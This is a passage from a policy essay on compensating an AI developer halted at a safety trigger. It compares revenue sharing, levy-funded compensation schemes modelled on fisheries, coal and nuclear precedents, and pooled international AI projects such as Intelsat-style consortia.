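If Birch has to give up $2 billion, it is fair to ask why the money should go to Alder's shareholders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Their grounds include human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and the fact that inventors build on knowledge that humanity accumulated together. They contrast the family of London surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than a century with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. They also note that one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day.

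If need alone decided the matter, the public would have a stronger claim than Alder's owners. But the public's claim is much broader than Alder's. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, people have a claim to benefit from all of AI, including whatever Alder and Birch earn in ordinary years, so a halt is an odd time to collect on it. Alder's claim is for a particular loss that it bore for everyone's safety and its rivals did not.

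That claim is also small enough to leave some of the rivals' gain unspent. On the earlier argument, Alder can't claim the profits of a model it hasn't made safe, and it can claim only for the extra months it was halted compared with Birch. Suppose $1.5 billion of Alder's $3 billion loss was spent on idle chips, and Birch later halts for two months to Alder's six. Alder's claim is then four-sixths of $1.5 billion, or $1 billion. Half of the rivals' gain would pay it, and the public could have a share of the rest. Nobody can calculate the claim until Birch's halt ends, so Alder might first need a repayable advance like the one in the fur seal treaty.

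### Less reason to race, and less reason to compete

Sharing profits could make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing clause to an existing model in which safety work slows a company down, the fastest company wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose the companies consider losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where full safety slows a company by 1. The leader then takes only enough care to have a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster (0.2 ÷ 0.5), because any more would let the rival overtake it.

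If the winner has to give three-quarters of the prize to causes that both companies value at 60 cents on the dollar, coming second is less bad, so the rival pushes less hard and the leader can be completely safe. The leader keeps a quarter of the prize and values the donated part at 45 percent of the whole, so its expected payoff rises from 40 to 70 percent of the prize. But a leader that is already far enough ahead to be safe only loses money by signing such an agreement. It would have to join before it knew how large its lead was, or be compelled to.

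Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a smaller prize for winning the market would slow the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing the best human experts. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. In the baseline, the winner's prize is half of the industry's final value. The companies put half of their computing power into research to make models more capable, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the winner had to split half of its prize equally among all three companies, only a quarter of the industry's final value would depend on winning. Research would fall to about 8 percent of computing power, the takeoff would last about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe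 would drop to 49 percent.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan finds that the contest for the prize matters less if the danger is lower to begin with. The calculation also assumes that the sharing is permanent. If Birch had to share its profits only while Alder was halted, the prize for winning the market would barely shrink, and the race would slow by much less.

Gan's model leaves out prices and what customers gain from AI, so it doesn't capture the harm that profit sharing does. Suppose Birch can win a $100 million customer contract away from Alder that would cost $95 million to serve. A 7.5 percent share of revenue would turn Birch's $5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss, so Birch would raise its price or turn the customer away. A 50 percent share of profit would leave Birch with $2.5 million, so it would still have a reason to make the sale. If Birch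 had to hand over all of its extra profit, it would have no reason to take on Alder's customers, and they would be stuck with an aging model.

A share swap has the same effect for as long as it lasts, whether or not anyone is halted. If the contract would have earned Alder the same $5 million, Birch's original owners gain on their Birch shares and lose on their Alder shares. The contract is worth $3 million to them with 20 percent swapped, and $1 million with 40 percent, the swap that matches handing over the whole gain. With 50 percent swapped, it is worth nothing to them. At that point, neither group of owners would have any financial reason to offer the other's customers a lower price or a better product, just as if the two companies had merged. Such private deals would also carry the antitrust risk that Felstead describes for cooperation between developers.

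Customers would lose least if Alder temporarily received about half of its rivals' extra profit. That profit could only be estimated roughly, but an error would cost Birch only half as much as it would if Alder took everything. Alder would recover about $1 billion of its $3 billion loss. Its claim on its rivals would end with the halt, and Birch would still have good reason to build a better model and sell it cheaply.

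## Compensation funds and who should pay into them

A compensation fund is money set aside under fixed rules to pay those who bear a halt. Revenue sharing requires working out how much Birch gained while Alder was stopped, whereas a fund requires working out only what Alder lost and can collect the money before any halt begins. No AI law or agreement appears to have created such a fund. The closest existing schemes paid the owners of fishing boats, coal plants and nuclear reactors, so all of them would need adapting.

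A fund's designers must decide which losses it covers, who pays into it, how much it can pay out, and what conduct disqualifies a developer from payment.

### What counts as a loss

Alder could claim for three kinds of loss. Wasted spending is money it had already committed and gets nothing for, such as rent on idle chips. Added cost is money it has to spend because of the halt, such as fees for extra outside tests or bonuses to keep its engineers. Lost profit is what its next model would have earned.

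The best-known test for added cost comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 richer countries have paid into a fund that covers the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer countries that give up the chemicals. A cost is incremental if it arises only because of the treaty, and the fund subtracts any savings. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment that saves it $200,000 in running costs, its incremental cost is $800,000. The cost is agreed when it is approved by a committee with equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries. The committee won't pay to convert production lines installed after July 1995, which stops anyone from building a polluting factory to collect the money.

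A fund for AI could borrow both rules. Alder would have to subtract whatever its training chips earned by serving customers during the halt, and it could not claim for chips it ordered after its own tests showed it was close to the trigger. But the Montreal fund is a precedent only for how to calculate payments, because it paid poorer countries, not market leaders. DuPont, the largest maker of the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, had to stop making them in the United States, its home country, without payment from the fund.

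Germany paid large companies for lost profit when it decided to close its coal plants. A 2020 law ends coal power by 2038 at the latest and promises €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the two main producers of electricity from lignite, a soft brown coal. European Union law restricts subsidies to companies, so the payments needed the European Commission's approval.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) explains why the reviewers doubted the German figures. The calculation of lost profit assumed that without the law the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years. It used price forecasts from 2018, although carbon permits had since become more expensive. Germany supplied separate data for only two generating units. It had discounted future profits by 7.5 percent a year, which makes a euro earned 50 years from now worth less than 3 cents today.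 The Commission asked whether even that rate allowed for enough uncertainty.

The European Commission approved the payment to RWE in December 2023, after Germany had revised the calculation. By then RWE had agreed to stop burning coal in 2030 instead of 2038, for the same €2.6 billion. The Commission concluded that RWE's lost profits were higher than the payment, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023). RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) adds that the money will arrive in installments by 2030 and that the company had already shut five units.

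LEAG had to wait until November 2025 and accept stricter terms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes a payment in two stages. Germany first covers fixed added costs, including support for workers who lose their jobs and the extra expense of restoring the mines. It calculates lost profit by an agreed formula only when each plant closes, and the total can't exceed €1.75 billion. Leuschner (2025), in *November 2025*, reports that the Commission insisted on the stages to avoid overpaying.

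The officials argued for years about a coal plant's future profits, even though it sells a standard product in a market with decades of records. Alder would be claiming lost profits on a model that doesn't exist yet, in a market where the best model changes every few months. Compensation that covered wasted spending and added costs, but not lost profits, would avoid most of that dispute. It would also fit the earlier moral argument, under which Alder has little claim to lost profits and pays to make its own model safe.

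### The boats that stayed

In the 1990s, too many boats fished for pollock in the Bering Sea off Alaska. Officials limited the total catch but not each boat's share, so every crew raced to fill its hold before the season closed. Congress responded with the *American Fisheries Act* (1998), which permanently barred nine large factory ships from the fishery and paid their owners $90 million.

Taxpayers gave only $15 million of this. The government lent the other $75 million and recovered it from the boats that delivered pollock to plants on or near the shore, at six-tenths of a cent per pound. NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program* records an interest rate of 7.09 percent and a final payment in February 2020, 20 years after collection began. By then the inshore boats had paid $147.3 million, almost half of it interest.

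They could afford it because the same law gave them more fish. Their share of the main quota rose from 35 to 50 percent, according to GAO's *American Fisheries Act Produces Benefits* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office. The industry valued the fishery's products at about $700 million a year, so the extra share was worth roughly $95 million a year in sales, while the fee averaged about $7.4 million. The remaining factory ships also had nine fewer competitors, but they paid nothing toward the loan, and their part of the industry gave up quota.

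GAO found that after the buyout, the remaining factory ships got 20 percent more usable product from each pound of fish, and crews no longer felt they had to go out in the worst weather. Most of the improvement came from another part of the law, which let boats form cooperatives and divide the quota among themselves. Because their shares were guaranteed, the boats no longer needed to race each other for fish, as they still would have after a buyout alone.

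For AI, the loan is the most useful part of the scheme. Alder's bills are due during the halt, while Birch's contributions would come in slowly, and a government loan could cover the gap. But the inshore boats got a permanent, measurable gain in return for their fee. Birch's gain is much less certain, so the pollock case supports charging Birch only if its halt turns out to be shorter than Alder's.

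Congress also limited cooperative members to their past share of other fisheries, because they no longer had to rush for pollock and could have used the spare time to catch cod that other crews would otherwise have caught. Small companies that run finished models for customers might need similar protection from a halted Alder, which could undercut them using thousands of chips that the fund was partly paying for.

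### An insurer that belongs to the reactor owners

Developers could instead all pay before anyone knows who will cross the trigger first. American nuclear utilities have done this since 1980 through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. NEIL covers essentially the whole American market for nuclear utility property insurance, according to a June 2026 rating by AM Best, an agency that assesses insurers. Members pay premiums every year and can owe more after heavy losses.

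In 2013, NEIL agreed to pay Duke Energy $835 million after Duke decided to retire the Crystal River plant in Florida, whose concrete containment building had cracked during repair work. Insurance Day's *NEIL facing largest payout ever after Duke decides to retire Crystal River* describes this as the biggest payout in the insurer's history. In 2015, NEIL paid $400 million to settle a claim over the San Onofre plant in California, where new steam generators had failed (World Nuclear News, *$400 million insurance settlement for San Onofre outages*, 2015). The plant's main owner, Southern California Edison (2015), announced that 95 percent of the net proceeds would benefit customers.

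NEIL's policies would probably not cover a regulator's order to close an undamaged reactor, even without an explicit exclusion. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* describes the policies as covering accidental interruptions and damage, and such an order is not an accident. At San Onofre, broken equipment had caused the outage, although the federal regulator had also told Edison not to restart without permission. Alder's halt would not result from broken equipment, so an AI insurer would have to write a new kind of policy to cover it.

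Kaufman, Bodilly and colleagues (1980), in *Unplanned Electric Shutdowns*, studied four cases, including Surry One, a Virginia reactor that federal regulators had ordered to close. They noted that a plant in this position is able to run but not allowed to, which is also Alder's situation. On balance, they favored insurance for shutdowns in general, with a deductible to keep utilities careful. Without insurance, they thought customers should pay for a shutdown that regulators ordered, unless the utility was to blame.

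That last suggestion suits a local monopoly, which has customers who can't leave and profits limited by a regulator. Alder has neither. Kaufman and colleagues also start from the principle that whoever carries a risk should earn a return for it. Investors in frontier AI hope for very large returns, which are arguably partly compensation for the risk of a halt.

A mutual insurer would also have trouble spreading the risk. The United States has perhaps five frontier AI developers, and if one crosses the threshold for a halt in January, another will probably cross it by summer. The insurer would then face several claims in a row, each a large part of its yearly income. Nuclear reactors are easier to insure this way because the country has more than 90 of them, and an accident at one rarely means an accident at another. An insurer for AI developers could stay solvent by paying each member only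 for the time its halt lasted beyond the halts other members later serve, which is also the fairer rule.

Common ownership would at least give Birch a reason to care about Alder's precautions, because Birch would share the cost of Alder's halt. NEIL runs a loss-prevention program with its members for this reason. An AI insurer would need its own inspectors, since Alder would be unlikely to let Birch's engineers examine its training runs.

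### Waiting for volunteers

Ecuador tried to fund its compensation through voluntary donations. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, one of the most biologically diverse places on earth, if the rest of the world paid half of the oil's expected revenue. That came to $3.6 billion over 13 years. A United Nations agency agreed to hold the money, and donors would get certificates that Ecuador would have to redeem if it ever drilled.

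By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.5 percent of the target. Governments and others had pledged roughly $100 million more, some of it for related projects. Correa ended the scheme that month, and drilling began in 2016. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted by about 59 to 41 percent to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad.

Several things went wrong. A country that gave nothing would benefit from the forest and the climate as much as one that gave a billion dollars. Donors could not be sure that a later president would keep the promise, and Germany's development minister objected to paying a country for doing nothing. A voluntary fund for halted AI developers would have all these problems and would also depend on donations to some of the richest companies in the world, so contributions would have to be compulsory.

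That leaves the developers or the taxpayer to pay. German taxpayers are paying for the coal closures through the federal budget, and a government can't run out of contributors. But Kaufman and colleagues ranked direct subsidies among the least fair ways to cover a shutdown, because people who had no part in it pay for it. Taxpayers have a better reason to lend the money than to give it, since a levy would repay them, as it did with the pollock loan, and the halted company would still get its money in time.

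If every developer pays the levy, Alder pays part of its own compensation. A leader the size of Anthropic would supply about 45 percent of the fund, based on the revenue estimate below. Charging only the developers that continue would avoid this, but it would put the whole cost on companies that may soon have to halt too. A levy on every developer in ordinary years, with a later surcharge on any rival whose halt turned out to be shorter than Alder's, would come closest to charging each company for what it gained.

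### Caps, deductibles and forfeits

A cap protects the fund from one long halt. It can limit the daily payment, the number of paid days, or the total, as Germany did for LEAG. A limit on days gives Alder the strongest reason to finish its safety work, because after the last paid day it bears the full cost again. That limit would be unfair if the regulator caused the delay, so days Alder spent waiting for a decision should not count toward it.

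A deductible instead leaves the first part of the loss with Alder. NEIL's outage cover often begins only after about 12 weeks. With the same wait, Alder would be paid for just six days of a 90-day halt. This would keep the fund cheap and reserve its money for long halts, where Alder's legal claim is also strongest. But a developer deciding whether to report a bad test result would be thinking mostly about those first 12 weeks, so the fund would give it almost no reason to be honest. A deductible of a quarter or a third of each day's loss would weaken that incentive less.

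Payment also has to depend on conduct. Before they were paid, the pollock owners had to certify that eight of the ships would be scrapped by the end of 2000 and would not fish in the meantime. The owner of the ninth had to certify that the ship would not fish abroad for stocks that also live in American waters. If an owner broke the promise, the government could suspend the fishing permits of every vessel that owner had a stake in, including vessels outside the buyout.

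This penalty would suit AI well. Alder could receive its money each month, after inspectors had checked that its chips were not training a stronger model. If it trained one in secret, or moved the work to a subsidiary abroad, it would have to repay everything. It could also lose permission to train at any of its sites, since repayment alone would do little to deter a company that could gain far more from a hidden model.

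The fund should penalize carelessness less than concealment. Suppose Alder skipped some of the required precautions and then finds that its model has crossed the trigger. If the rules deny it any payment for skipping them, it gains nothing from the fund by reporting the result, but if they only halve the payment, it still has something to gain. The fund could therefore reduce the payment for poor precautions and cancel it entirely for hiding a result, falsifying tests or deliberately prolonging the halt.

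Germany used timing in a similar way for hard coal plants. From 2020 it held auctions in which owners bid for payments to close early, and from 2027 it can order the remaining plants to close without compensation. Owners who held out for a better price risked getting nothing. Germany didn't use auctions for lignite because two companies owned about 90 percent of the capacity, and auctions would not work for frontier AI for the same reason. But a halt fund could copy the declining payment by giving its full rate only to developers that report within, say, a week of the test.

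### What 1 percent would raise

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $67 billion a year. Its competitors' AI revenue is harder to estimate, because Google, Meta and SpaceX earn most of their money from other businesses. If OpenAI sells about $40 billion of AI a year and the other frontier developers together sell $43 billion, the total is $150 billion, and a levy of 1 percent would raise $1.5 billion a year. The $43 billion figure is little better than a guess.

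The cost of a 90-day halt depends on what the fund covers. The table assumes that Anthropic is the halted company and uses the earlier figure of $4.8 billion for 90 days of research computing. The first row also assumes that half of Anthropic's research chips are switched to paid work that covers their cost, a quarter are used for the safety work needed to end the halt, and a quarter sit idle.

The last two rows estimate lost profit, assuming that a halt costs Anthropic one quarter of revenue growth. Its revenue grew by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11 percent, which would make the lost profit about $0.6 billion. But Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it grows. If none of its costs fell, the lost profit would be the whole $5.2 billion.

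| What the fund covers | Cost of a 90-day halt | Levy needed to raise it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of research computing, idle | $1.2 billion | 0.8% |
| All research computing, idle | $4.8 billion | 3.2% |
| Lost profit at an 11% margin | $0.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Lost profit if no costs fall | $5.2 billion | 3.5% |

A year of the 1 percent levy would cover the cost of the idle chips in the first row, with $300 million left over, but less than a third of the cost if all the research chips sat idle. The two estimates of lost profit differ by a factor of nine because of one accounting assumption, which is another reason to leave lost profit out.

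The levy would raise money too slowly to work without savings or a loan. If Anthropic were halted and only its rivals paid, 1 percent of their $83 billion in annual sales would bring in about $200 million during the 90 days. The government could advance the rest. At the pollock loan's interest rate, the rivals would repay $1.2 billion in about 19 months, or $4.8 billion in a little under eight years. Either loan would be repaid sooner if their sales kept growing.

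A 1 percent levy would do little harm to competition. Birch would keep $4 million of its $5 million profit on the $100 million contract that a 7.5 percent share turned into a loss. Applying the levy to all of a company's revenue would raise several times more, but most of the extra money would come from advertising at Google and Meta, which has nothing to do with who crosses the trigger.

These sums are also close to what might be needed for developers to report honestly. One year of the levy would just reach the bottom of the range that made a developer both careful and honest in the earlier invented example.

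### Paying very rich companies to stop

Many people will object to any such payment. Alder built something dangerous in the hope of great profit, and the public has already borne part of the risk without being asked. A company like Anthropic could easily pay even the full $4.8 billion out of its cash. If the government pays the companies that come closest to danger, it teaches them that being dangerous can earn them money. Germany's minister had much the same fear about Yasuní.

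The main reply is that payment can buy consent. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after richer countries agreed to create the fund. Germany rejected closing its coal plants without compensation because that would have interfered more with the owners' property. RWE and LEAG gave up their right to sue in return for the money. Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* includes the argument that the payments were largely a settlement, which spared Germany the legal uncertainty that had followed its nuclear closures.

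The value of Alder's consent depends on how much trouble Alder could cause by withholding it. Germany had just lost part of a long case brought by its reactor owners, so their promise not to sue was valuable. Alder would probably lose a lawsuit over a 90-day halt, so the government should not pay much to avoid one. It might reasonably pay more before a halt with no end date.

With Alder's consent, the bargain could also include two things that a court order would not: Alder's safety method, whose confidential details the government might otherwise have to pay for, and the help of its engineers in testing Birch's model. Payment for the method could follow the Montreal rule, so that Alder recovered the cost of the work and the other developers paid for something they would use. This is easier to defend than paying Alder for idle chips, because the public gets more safety for the money.

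Getting developers to disclose early is a stronger reason to pay them than getting their consent, but the payment needed for early disclosure falls as detection improves. A law could therefore start with a modest fund and require a review every year or two to lower the rate of compensation as inspectors get better. Without these cuts, developers would come to treat the payment as an entitlement and lobby to keep it.

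The objection is also much weaker if the developers supply the money. Taxpayers would then be lending for a year or two, and the companies would be paying for a risk they create together. Customers would bear some of the levy through higher prices, but at 1 percent the amount would be small. On these terms, an industry fund that covered part of the cost of idle chips and paid nothing for lost profit would be defensible, but a fund that used taxes to replace Alder's profits would not be.

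Cedar would still pay nothing. A treaty could require Cedar's government to contribute, as the Montreal Protocol requires of its richer members, but a government that refused to halt Cedar would have little reason to sign.

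## Pooling frontier development in one international project

Under priority, revenue sharing or compensation funds, Alder, Birch and Cedar would still race as separate companies. Pooled development would end the race above the trigger, because the three would hold shares in one joint project and only that project could train past the trigger. If the project had to halt for six months at a cost of $3 billion, an owner with 40 percent would lose $1.2 billion and an owner with 20 percent would lose $600 million. No owner would gain on another, because none could spend those months building a stronger model of its own.

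Pooling works only if everyone who can reach the trigger either joins or accepts the ban. If Cedar does neither, Alder and Birch have only formed a larger leader for Cedar to chase. Pooling also goes further than having separate companies exchange shares, which spreads the loss from a halt but lets the race continue.

Advocates of pooling mostly want to make AI safer or to share power over it, and nobody appears to have designed a pool to compensate a halted leader. Their plans would therefore need to be adapted to answer Alder's complaint.

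### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The oldest of these ideas comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

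Under this promise, the trailing company stops. If Birch had made the promise and thought Alder careful enough, Birch would stop training in January and send its engineers to help with Alder's safety work. Alder would keep its lead over Birch and might restart sooner. But the charter doesn't say who would own the result, and Birch itself would decide whether Alder was "value-aligned". As a competitor, Birch could easily decide that it wasn't.

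The promise still seems to be formally in force. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required the new for-profit company to use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it remained committed to the promise and to describe how it was preparing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work, beginning with "democratization". In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of November 30, OpenAI says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", a view in tension with its promise to stop competing.

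The restructuring may have made the promise easier to keep. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, so if stopping qualified as a safety decision, they could not weigh investors' losses against it. It is unclear whether it would qualify, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". All but one of the directors of the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company are also directors of the company.

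The timing condition may soon be met. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, about two years from now. His forecast is for the whole field, and full automation of AI research is not quite OpenAI's definition of AGI. Even so, OpenAI would be wise to settle soon who decides whether a competitor such as Anthropic is the careful project it had in mind.

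### A single laboratory, a satellite company and an open frontier

The most far-reaching proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would jointly fund it, share its benefits equitably and ban such work everywhere else, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

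MAGIC would treat Alder and its two rivals alike by closing all three companies' frontier businesses. But MAGIC's members are states, so Alder's owners would get nothing unless governments chose to pay them. Closure would give Alder a much stronger legal claim than a 90-day halt would, especially if the consortium took over its model.

In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought suggested a more commercial model. They studied Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. They think it is a better comparison for AI than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes. In their view, Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the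 United States gained more this way than it would have alone.

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held 61 percent, Western Europe 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia the remaining 8.5 percent. The negotiators based these shares on forecasts of each country's international telephone traffic. Newcomers could buy up to 17 percent, which would come from the founders in proportion to their holdings, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). New agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the network, and by the 1980s the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter. The system was far larger by then, and the other members had paid for their shares.

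AT&T, the company that had been ahead, got a less generous deal. In July 1962 it launched Telstar, which relayed live television across the Atlantic. The next month Congress decided that a new private company, Comsat, would represent the United States in the global network. When Comsat sold its shares in 1964, it reserved half for communications companies, and AT&T bought about 29 percent of the total. AT&T could invest on the same terms as other carriers, but it received no shares for having launched first. Alder and Birch could likewise own shares in a national company that held their country's stake in an AI project.

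The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Although the scenario includes an international body called the Consortium, it is not a pool in this sense, because companies would stay separate and each country would regulate its own. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the companies would "basically publish everything" about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stayed private. Other companies and countries would then catch up, which he wants because he thinks a monopoly or oligopoly over AI would be terrible. Alder's complaint that a halt lets its rivals close the gap would be dismissed under this plan, since closing the gap is one of its aims.

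| Design | Members | Control | Ownership | Treatment of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise | OpenAI and the project ahead of it | Left to a later agreement | Not specified | Continues, with OpenAI's help |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Member states jointly | Member states | Has to leave the frontier; payment not settled |
| Intelsat model | States, each through a company or agency | Votes weighted by share | Members, in proportion to what they invest | Its country starts with the largest share; the company can buy in |
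| AI 2040 | The United States and China first, then others | Each government regulates its own companies | Companies keep their owners | Keeps its business but publishes its methods and loses its lead |

Some plans would pool the work of only the countries that are behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" outside the American and Chinese camps, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, so these countries have good reason to combine. But a pool without Alder can't resolve Alder's complaint, and it would create a better-funded rival that could gain on Alder during a halt.

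### Shares in an oil field

Oil companies have long experience of dividing the oil from a shared reservoir by formula. A reservoir often lies under land leased to several companies, and American law traditionally let each company keep whatever its wells brought up, even oil that flowed in from under a neighbor's land. Each company therefore drilled and pumped as fast as it could. Fast pumping wastes the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so the companies recovered less oil in total.

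Under unitization, the owners of an oil reservoir choose one operator to develop all of it and divide the costs and output by agreed shares. If the operator shuts down a well on one company's land, that company still receives its share of the oil from the other wells, so it has no grounds for complaint. A developer halted within a pooled AI project would be in a closely similar position.

Agreeing on the shares is much harder. Companies usually base them on some mix of acreage, past production and the estimated oil under each lease. In the 1980s, economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap studied negotiations in Texas and New Mexico that had lasted years, largely because each company had its own estimate of its lease's value and no reason to trust anyone else's. A formula that counts past production also encourages companies to drill extra wells before they sign.

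The owners of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska made a different mistake when they split the oil one way and the gas another. BP held about half of the oil but only about a seventh of the gas above it, while ARCO and Exxon held most of the gas. The companies spent years arguing over how to use the gas, because a choice that produced more oil could cost the gas owners money. They largely ended the conflict around 2000 by making each owner's share of the gas equal to its share of the oil. An AI pool would risk the same conflict if Alder received 60 percent of the income from new models but paid only 20 percent of the cost of making them safe. Each owner's share of the income should equal its share of the safety costs.

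### What Alder's lead is worth in the formula

Suppose the three developers base their shares on capability, computing power and cash. Each developer's share is

share = (a × capability) + (b × computing power) + (c × cash)

where a, b and c are weights that add up to 1, and each input is the developer's percentage of the three companies' total. These inputs are invented:

| Input | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
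|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Computing power | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Cash | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Alder has the best model, while Birch has more chips and a rich parent company. If capability has a weight of 60 percent and the other two have 20 percent each, Alder's share is 30 + 7 + 4, or 41 percent. Other weights give different results:

| Weights: capability / computing power / cash | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
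|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Equal | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 29% | 45% | 26% |

Moving ten points of weight from cash to capability raises Alder's share of the project by three points. If computing power and cash have equal weights, Alder gets the largest share only when capability has more than half the total weight.

How the companies measure capability could matter even more than its weight. Nobody can count capability the way they count chips or dollars. If the companies used test scores of 100, 90 and 80, Alder would have 37 percent of the total capability instead of 50. In the first row, its share of the project would fall from 41 to 33 percent, and Birch would become the largest owner. Alder would argue for measuring capability by months of lead, and Birch for using test scores.

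If the companies set their shares in the project by measuring capability on the day the first of them crossed the trigger, each would have a strong reason to rush toward it, much as an oil company has reason to drill before it signs a pooling agreement. They should instead fix the shares well before any company is close to the trigger, or base them on capability at a date that has already passed.

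A share for capability would pay Alder for the model and methods it is handing over, not for the halt. The project will use them, so the other owners should pay for them as they would for chips. Alder would then bear its part of any later halt like everyone else. If newcomers later bought 17 percent of the project on Intelsat's terms, Alder's stake would fall from 41 percent to 34 percent, and the money they paid would make up for the difference.

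### Why the leader might hold out

A leader that expects to win the race may prefer to stay out of a joint project. Suppose one safe joint project would be worth $100 billion to its owners, while a race would be worth only $70 billion to the companies combined, because they would duplicate each other's spending and might cause a disaster. If Alder expects to win 55 percent of the race's value, racing is worth $38.5 billion to it, so it would accept a 41 percent share of the joint project but not 35 percent.

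Alder might also demand far more than 41 percent. If Birch expects 30 percent of the value from racing and Cedar expects 15 percent, together they need only $31.5 billion from the pool to be as well off as they would be racing. Alder could therefore ask for as much as 68.5 percent, and all three could waste a year arguing over the gap.

Halting only the leader would weaken its bargaining position. If a three-month halt cut Alder's expected part of the race to 40 percent, racing would be worth only $28 billion to it, and even the 29 percent share would look attractive. Birch and Cedar would therefore want to delay the deal until Alder was halted, while Alder would want to sign before then. In a reply to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo makes the same point about countries, saying that the one falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader.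 The best time to agree is while several companies could still plausibly finish first.

The law can also override a holdout. In Oklahoma, the owners of 63 percent of an oil field can obtain an order requiring the rest to join. Texas has no such general law, and companies there divided one large field, Slaughter, into 28 separate units. The companies spent $156 million on extra wells to stop oil from crossing the boundaries between units, according to Wiggins and Libecap. Congress could pass a law like Oklahoma's for Alder and Birch, and the companies would need its permission anyway, since a private agreement to stop competing would conflict with antitrust law.

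No legislature can compel Cedar's government to join a pool. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and set up its own satellite organization, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. A halt without pooling faces the same obstacle, since the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also depends on the United States and China both signing. A pool at least gives a reluctant country more reason to sign, because it would gain a share of the frontier rather than only lose the right to approach it.

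### Control of the only frontier project

The strongest objection to pooling is that whoever controlled the pool could use its AI against everyone else. Only the pool would be allowed to train past the trigger, so it would have the most powerful AI in the world. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a halt without pooling, because then nobody is supposed to have such a model.

An owner's share of the project can differ from its share of control. With shares of 41, 37 and 22 percent, any two owners have a majority, so under simple majority rule Cedar has as much power as Alder. If decisions require two-thirds, Alder and Birch can pass anything together and each can block the other, while Cedar's vote never changes the outcome. Cedar's government would probably not join on those terms. Early Intelsat used a rule between these two. The United States could block important decisions with its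 61 percent, but to pass one it needed the support of other members holding at least another 12.5 percentage points.

Critics also find voting rules missing from AI 2040. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario explains in detail how governments would watch each other's chips but barely explains how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents resolve a dispute over a risky training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation. That is a fair defense of a plan that keeps companies separate, but a pool would need real rules because its members would have to decide together what to build and who could use it.

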